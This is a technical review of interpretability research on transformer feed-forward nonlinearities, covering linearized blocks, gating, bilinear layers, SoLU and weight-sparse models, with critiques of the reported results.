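A straight line can fit a detector well on average, but the fit is worst where the neuron's pattern is clearly present or clearly absent. Suppose a GELU neuron's pre-activation z follows the standard normal distribution. The best linear fit to its activation is 0.5z + 0.28, which accounts for 72% of the variance. At z = 3, however, the line gives 1.78 when the real activation is 3.00, and at z = −3 it gives −1.22 when the real activation is almost zero.

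Something similar happens when a linear map replaces a whole block. Balogh measured how much this replacement changed the loss on each token. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was only 0.003 nats, but the 95th percentile was 0.45, enough to cut the probability of the correct token by more than a third. The worst 5% of tokens therefore add at least 0.0225 nats to the average loss, which is about the total effect of replacing the layer (he puts the effect at 1.6% to 2.5% for each of layers 2 to 15). On the remaining tokens, increases and decreases in loss roughly cancel.

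A block could therefore contain many detectors for rare patterns and still show only a small average drop in performance when its nonlinearity is removed or replaced. The test text also came from Wikipedia, so it may contain few of the inputs for which some detectors matter, such as computer code.

### Choosing between the linear map and the full block

Balogh also trained a switch that selects either the linear map or the full block for each token. The simplest version is a logistic classifier that compares a weighted sum of the block's input coordinates with a threshold. For training, he labeled the linear map as safe for the half of the tokens whose loss it increased least.

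In GPT-2 Medium, switches sent between 25% and 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. The switches were still poor classifiers. Given one token that could safely skip the nonlinearity and one that could not, a switch ranked them correctly only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most mistakes did not do much harm because the nonlinearity has little effect on most tokens.

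In four of the 23 layers tested, the best switch lowered perplexity by at most 0.10%. Balogh takes this as evidence that the full block was overfitting. But he chose the best of four switch designs for each layer and measured the result on 12,000 tokens, so such small gains could be due to chance. He estimates that switches in all these layers would reduce the model's computation by about 21%, but doesn't report the perplexity with all of them running.

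Balogh tested an early impression that the switches separate function words like "the" from content words. He split the block's input into the token's own embedding and everything that attention and earlier blocks had added. In layer 23, a switch that used only the added part ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 60.9% for one that used the whole input and 56.7% for one that used only the token embedding. Balogh concludes that context determines where the nonlinearity is needed.

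This comparison is not clear-cut, because earlier blocks also process the token and their outputs can carry information about it. The same table lists a predictor called "token type", which scored 60.7%, but the paper doesn't explain it.

A test on new text gives better evidence. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in layer 12, then looked for them in other Wikipedia articles. He found 149 of them, and only 47 still met the criterion. For 40 of the 149, the linear map did better than the full block. Balogh also measured how much worse the linear map did than the full block, on average, for each token. The correlation between these averages in the two sets of articles was 0.04. In a collection of fiction, it was −0.06. Some of the averages came from as few as ten occurrences, so noise would lower the correlation even if certain tokens did need the nonlinearity more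 often. Still, a list of tokens is a poor guide to when the nonlinearity is needed, as we would expect if blocks respond to combinations of a word and its context.

### Several blocks at once

Replacing several layers at once raises perplexity more than the small increases from replacing each one alone would suggest. Replacing layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium together raised perplexity by 17.9%, while four separate increases of 2.5% would compound to about 10%. Replacing 12 middle layers raised it by 246%.

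Balogh then fine-tuned the version with four linear layers on Wikipedia text and compared several results with the original model.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Four linear layers, before fine-tuning | +17.9% |
| Four linear layers, after 2,000 steps | −10.2% |
| Four linear layers, after further training | −13.5% |
| Original blocks with the same amount of fine-tuning | −14.8% |
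| Four layers that mix the linear map and the full block | −17.3% |

The table doesn't support Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinear blocks in these layers were "actively harmful." Fine-tuning on Wikipedia improved prediction of Wikipedia text slightly more when the blocks stayed nonlinear. Only the last version beat that nonlinear control, by about 3%, and it kept the nonlinear blocks and added a second path beside them. Fine-tuning also made the linearized models worse at predicting fiction, by 38.6% for the version in the second row and 19.7% for the mixed one.

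In a related experiment, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) removed the activation function from a gated model but kept the multiplication (*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*). They took TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU blocks, replaced SiLU with z · σ(βz), and lowered β from 1 to 0 during fine-tuning. At β = 0 the logistic function σ always equals one half, so the gate outputs z/2 and each neuron computes half the product of two dot products.

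After 400 million tokens of fine-tuning, the loss was about 0.05 nats higher (about 5% higher perplexity) than in a control that kept its original blocks and had the same fine-tuning, and the gap was still shrinking. The model could therefore do without most of what SiLU contributed, but the experiment doesn't show that it could do without nonlinearity, because multiplying two readings is also nonlinear.

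### ReLU, GELU and gated blocks

Models trained from the start with different nonlinearities give similar results. Shazeer compared the main options in 2020, using a model that fills in missing stretches of text. Narang, Chung and colleagues repeated the comparison in a larger survey, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). The table gives the final loss on held-out text for models with matching parameter counts. ReGLU is a gated block with ReLU in the gate.

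| Block | Shazeer | Narang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.838 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.838 |
| SiLU | 1.683 | 1.847 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.798 |
| ReGLU | 1.645 | 1.803 |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | 1.792 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.789 |

ReLU and GELU reached practically the same final loss, so GELU's smooth bend and small negative values made no measurable difference here. Adding a gate to the GELU block lowered the loss by 0.046 in both studies. The bilinear block, which has no activation function, also beat every ungated block in the table. Most of the gain therefore comes from multiplying two readings, and the choice of function inside the gate matters less.

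The second study's confirmation is only partly independent, because Shazeer co-wrote it and both studies used the same family of software. Each final loss comes from a single full-length run, but losses in shorter repeated runs varied by only about 0.003 to 0.010, much less than the gain from gating.

### Why gating might help

In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that gated blocks learn faster. Their theory covers very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. In these networks, gradient descent reduces the error separately along many directions, quickly in some and slowly in others. The ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest is the condition number κ. Each step multiplies an upper limit on the loss by 1 − 1/κ, so halving this limit takes about 69 steps when κ is 100, but only about 7 when κ is 10.

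For two-layer networks with random inputs, Lyu and colleagues show that κ grows in proportion to n/d with ReLU and n/d² with ReGLU, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. The gate makes the weight changes for different examples more distinct, so learning from one example interferes less with the others. For example, if two inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and their weight changes do too, adding a gate lowers the similarity of the weight changes to about 0.25.

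The theory also predicts that ungated networks learn faster at first and fall behind later. Small networks trained on random data and handwritten digits showed this pattern. In GPT-2 and an image transformer, adding gates lowered the condition number. But at the same training loss, models with and without gates had about the same gap between training loss and loss on new data. This suggests that gates help models fit the data faster but don't otherwise improve how well they generalize.

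This explanation doesn't cover how neurons learn to respond to particular patterns, because if the weights barely move, the up-projection stays close to its random starting values. The theory is also compatible with the idea that gated neurons help because language models need products of features.

### Does a strong match need a strong response?

In a SwiGLU block, SiLU lets the gate grow without limit as its reading becomes more positive. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, replaced SiLU with a function that rises to a peak at a gate reading of 0.88 and then falls back toward zero:

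gate(z) = c · tanh(z)/cosh(z)

With c = 1, the gate is 0.50 at its peak but only 0.10 at a reading of 3. A very strong match on the gate reader therefore has less effect than a moderate one, unlike in an ordinary detector.

Models trained with this gate did almost as well as SwiGLU models. Over three pairs of runs, their loss was 0.11% lower with 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher with 30 million. Readings beyond the peak still occurred about 4% of the time in the larger model, but they supplied only 9% of the total squared activation. In the SwiGLU model, readings in the same range occurred 5% of the time and supplied 55%.

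Ge and colleagues then changed the gates of trained SwiGLU models without retraining them. In the 30-million-parameter model, capping the positive range raised the loss by 0.12 nats, and removing it raised the loss by 0.96 nats. The trained model relied on strong responses, but a model trained without those did equally well, so changing a trained model's gates doesn't show whether every model needs strong responses. These models are very small, and larger ones might make more use of the uncapped positive range.

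### SoLU: more readable neurons, with some features hidden

Other researchers changed the nonlinearity to make neurons easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax weight:

SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z)

With SoLU, neurons in the same block suppress one another's activations. If four neurons have pre-activations of (4, 0, 0, 0), the first has an activation of 3.79 and the rest have zero. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length, but SoLU reduces each activation to 0.5. A feature that depends on one neuron passes almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. This favors representing features with their own neurons.

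By itself, SoLU made neurons seem much more readable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU removed this penalty, and models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

Annotators spent a minute or two per neuron looking at the examples that activated it most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron counted as readable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. Annotators looked at 60 neurons from each model, so that last increase is about five neurons and could be chance.

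The extra LayerNorm also complicates the result. When SoLU shrinks all the activations because a feature is spread over many neurons, LayerNorm scales them back up. The annotators saw the activations before this step, but the down-projection receives the rescaled ones.

Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features by comparing examples from before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. Among about a thousand examples, weak activations were much more often unrelated to this pattern after the LayerNorm than before it. The person sorting the examples knew which side of the LayerNorm each came from, so the evidence is informal. But it fits the drop in performance without LayerNorm, and it suggests that the model still relied on features without their own neurons, which it carried in small activations.

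Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their readability measure, because strong activations are a poor guide to the weaker ones. SoLU made the top examples easier to read with almost no loss in performance, but it may have made other features harder to find.

### Bilinear blocks: readable weights

A bilinear block makes it possible to work out from the weights alone how the block computes a chosen output. Pearce and colleagues pick an output direction, such as the reader of a learned feature. The block's output along it is then a sum of products of input coordinates, which they rewrite as a sum of squares:

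output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

The vectors v are perpendicular directions in the input (eigenvectors), and each λ is a positive or negative weight (an eigenvalue). For a neuron that computes x₁x₂, the two directions are the sum and the difference of the features, with weights of ½ and −½. The four-neuron multiplier in the theory section approximates this same identity, which is exact here.

In a small model trained on children's stories, one learned output feature responds to words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and features that promote negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone, so together they work like an AND. Two of the squared terms approximated the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for large activations. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example,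 but in models with up to 335 million parameters, two terms gave correlations above 0.75 for most of the output features they tested.

These squared terms combine many neurons, so the method makes the block's computation easier to read but not its individual neurons. Pearce and colleagues don't report what share of neurons are readable. They also rely on sparse autoencoders for the output features. When they trained one autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59 while its reconstruction error hardly changed, so how simple the block's computation appears depends partly on the autoencoder.

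Bilinear blocks perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU blocks. In a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters, they reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for SwiGLU, after the same number of passes through the data. The bilinear blocks ran faster, so with equal training time the gap narrowed to 1.337 for bilinear and 1.336 for SwiGLU.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A neuron in an ordinary block reads from and writes to every coordinate of the stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept GELU but removed nearly all of these connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

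The researchers trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing each activation outside the circuit with its average value. At the same prediction loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense one.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block do most of the processing that a later attention head needs. One responds to opening quotation marks of either kind, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. The view of neurons as feature detectors describes these two very well, at least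 on this task.

In other circuits, some neurons also performed unrelated tasks, and some concepts were still spread over several neurons. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

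In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights in feed-forward blocks without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and, in a separate test, only where it didn't.

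Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it on the tokens where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens brings the increase down to 0.009, those tokens account for 10%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, the other tokens accounted for no more than 25%, and it applied to at most half of the text.

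On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70M, another dense model, 0.4% passed. Dense models may do worse partly because a single weight in them rarely has much effect, which leaves little to describe. But when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size, the sparse models still did better. Even among the sparse models' most influential weights, only about a quarter passed. A rule that passes also describes only when a weight matters, without explaining what the weight does.
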